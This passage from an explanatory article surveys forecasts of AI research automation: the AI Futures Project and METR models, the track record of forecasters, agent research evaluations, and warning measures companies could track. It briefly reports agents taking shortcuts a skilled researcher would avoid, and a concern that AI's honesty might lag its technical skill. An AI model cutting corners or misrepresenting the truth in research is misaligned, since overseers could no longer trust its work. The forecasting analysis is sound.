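The revenue method assumes that the leading company's revenue grows about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as it has so far. All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. However, the same people chose the inputs for all three, which weakens the evidence, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views.

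The full model adds a feedback loop in which faster coding speeds up the search for better algorithms, better algorithms make the next AI systems more capable, and those systems automate more of the coding. After the Automated Coder arrives, progress depends increasingly on "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try. The August version also accounts for the time it takes to train a model before a better algorithm is of any benefit, which makes an extremely fast takeoff less likely.

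### METR's simpler model

METR's model, which Thomas Kwa published in February 2026, has eight inputs and doesn't use time horizons. Its threshold is the point at which AI can do 99% of AI research tasks. By Amdahl's law, people would then get through research work 100 times as fast, if the automated tasks took no time. Two equations describe the feedback:

*S*′ = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

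*f* = 1 / (1 + (*E*/(*C* × *S*))^*v*).

*S* is software efficiency, and *S*′ is how fast it grows. *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. As *f* rises, people concentrate on the remaining tasks, which makes *S* grow faster. More efficient software and more computing power then raise *f* again. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much extra labour and computing power help, and *β* sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. AI can do half the tasks at capability level *E*, and *v* determines how quickly its share rises from there.

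At the rates of early 2026, the model gives a median date of 2032. The date depends most on two inputs, *β* and *v*. Going from 50% of tasks to 99% requires *C* × *S* to grow by a factor of 99^(1/*v*). Kwa considered values of 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2, so the required growth could range from about a thousandfold to 240 millionfold. *C* × *S* was growing about 13-fold a year in early 2026. At that pace, thousandfold growth would take under 3 years, and 240 millionfold growth would take 7 and a half.

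Changing the relative weights of labour and computing power in the model hardly affects the date, because both are growing quickly. This doesn't settle the dispute over whether a shortage of GPUs will hold research back, because the model assumes that plentiful labour can partly make up for scarce computing power, and one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests that it can't.

Some of the model's assumptions are deliberately cautious. For example, AI never automates 100% of the tasks, and an abundance of one kind of work never makes up for a lack of another. Kwa still thinks that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone slows it on purpose. In this model, a later date requires both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. Kwa wanted to test the model on past data, but there is almost none because AI did so little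 AI research before 2025.

### How accurate have forecasters been?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, some experts in a relevant field and others "superforecasters" with excellent records on other questions. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates their forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters underestimated them by more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

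A later panel also underestimated the pace of progress. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

Forecasts about mathematics were even less accurate. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI solved one, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026 and another,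 the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey in which over a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for a result of this kind. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Todd says he made two mistakes in his early forecasts. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of gains in benchmark scores as points rather than ratios. A model that has improved from 2% to 4% may next reach 8%, not 6%.

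Some forecasts were accurate or too fast. Most forecasters rightly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. In 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that, by early 2026, progress on the scenario's numerical predictions had run at about 65% of the pace it described. The project's estimate in August was 70–90%. Anthropic told the American government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel laureates in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives reasons for scepticism about that forecast.

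Forecasters have therefore tended to err in one direction on benchmarks, where tasks have clear answers. A consistent bias is a reason to correct forecasts, not evidence that nobody can make them. But applying the same correction to forecasts of research automation would be risky, because automating research also depends on work that benchmarks measure badly.

### Predictions about agents doing research

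The shadow evaluations came closer to testing whether anyone can forecast when AI research will be automated. Before seeing any results, twelve of the project's collaborators predicted how the agents would do. They knew the scaffold in detail but not the research questions.

| Possible outcome | Collaborators' prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A score of "weak accept" or better | Median chance of 30% | Neither paper |
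| A finding that interests the original authors | Median chance of 60% | Yes, minor ones |
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected them | Yes |
| A loop of errors that the agent can't resolve | 9 of 11 expected one | No |
| Obvious formatting mistakes | 7 of 11 expected them | Both papers were too long |

The two rejections don't show that 30% was too high, because two papers that each had an independent 30% chance of acceptance would both be rejected about half the time. People who study AI for a living clearly underestimated how well agents handle routine engineering work, but they mostly foresaw the agents' poor judgement.

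Forecasters also underestimated how much AI would speed up research. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's November assessment of Anthropic implies about 1.7. The AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast, which was less than three months old, put the chance of a factor of 1.7 or more by November at under 4%. In the square-root model of labour and computing power, speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 takes 2.9 times the labour if computing power stays fixed.

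### How dates moved after METR's report

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. A major reason was that the project now expected AI to speed up research less in the meantime. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder became earlier again, moving from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Also in 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

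METR's report had a larger effect. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) covers a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, the forecasters' median forecasts for its arrival ranged from May to November 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much.

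They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Runs of their model that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growing uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Trend in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

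The February date comes from keeping only the simulated futures in which AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast. This treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose the chance of so large a factor was 4% before the report, and METR was five times as likely to publish these findings if the factor was that large as if it wasn't. The chance would then be

(0.04 × 5) / (0.04 × 5 + 0.96) ≈ 17%.

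Lifland and colleagues could give the 4% little weight because their model was probably wrong, but then its other outputs, including February 2027, deserve less weight too. Also requiring the factor to be 1.2 in May gives a later date, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most runs that match November alone. The other methods aren't fully independent confirmation, since several rely on Anthropic's data.

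Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, simply extrapolating it implies superintelligence within a year. The main dispute is whether it will compound.

### Reasons to expect a later date

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and research judgement may improve more slowly than performance on those tasks. This seems the best reason to doubt that AI research will be automated by 2027. A forecast based on "research taste" addresses this doubt only if its measure of taste includes choosing questions as well as experiments.

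Some of the AI Futures Project's own members gave other reasons in August. Eli Lifland thought that a shortage of data might slow progress more than the model assumed. Brendan Halstead suggested that AI's technical skill might improve faster than its honesty and its judgement about what is true, so that companies couldn't hand over more work. Both also moved their dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, but within three months they had moved them to 2027. Unknown mistakes can make a forecast too early or too late, and the model's most visible error here was that it predicted too little acceleration.

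Most experts in Murphy and colleagues' survey forecast far slower progress than AI company leaders have warned of. They answered before METR's report came out. The experts also disagreed widely, with about half the variation in the forecasts coming from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Late dates also deserve some weight because progress may slow. Computing power and research staff are growing unusually fast now, and forecasters expect both to grow more slowly later. If automation needs a few more years of progress at today's rate, that progress may take much longer than a few years. The AI Futures Project therefore gives its forecast a long tail of late dates. It adds that evidence against early dates could make it less certain, because the remaining possibilities are spread over more years.

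### What could give warning

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that could show automation as it happens. Several are simple records a company could start keeping now, such as how its researchers divide their time, how many researchers it employs, and what its AI systems have permission to do.

No single measure is enough to track how far AI research has been automated. The share of research spending that goes on capital such as computing power, rather than on staff, should rise as AI replaces people, but it can also rise without any automation. If a company spends $2 billion on researchers and $6 billion on computing, doubling the computing raises that share from 75% to 86%. How researchers spend their time is more informative. A shift from writing code to checking it would suggest that they are delegating more. If the time spent on checking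 then fell while agents produced more, agents might have become more reliable, or people might have become less careful. A company could find out which by rechecking old work and counting the errors that its reviewers missed.

Chan and colleagues particularly worry about the combination of rising errors and growing use of AI in high-stakes decisions. Growing use of AI in these decisions could also be a warning sign of full automation. If managers began to let an AI system choose which large training runs to fund, they would be trusting it with the judgement that agents lacked in the open-ended tests. This evidence would be imperfect, because a company under pressure might hand over such decisions too early.

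Anthropic's safety policy also has a warning threshold. According to Cotra, the company crosses it when overall progress is, or seems likely to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A measure like this confirms that progress has accelerated but gives little advance warning.

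Public tests give less warning than they used to, because METR's older tasks are now too easy for the best models and its developer trials have become unreliable. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave as a possible substitute for the trials.

Companies have better information than outsiders, but they keep most of it secret. METR saw forecasts of a future model's results at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted some parts of METR's report so heavily that METR found it hard to describe what was missing. Outsiders therefore see a model's abilities only after the company has been using them, and they can't check whether its internal forecasts have been accurate.

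Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive measures to governments in confidence, and that these might be published only as industry-wide totals. Such totals would protect trade secrets but could hide a single company pulling ahead. Outside groups could estimate staff numbers and computing power from public sources.

Secrecy doesn't explain all of the surprise in November. Mowshowitz points out that about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic publicly estimated in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast.
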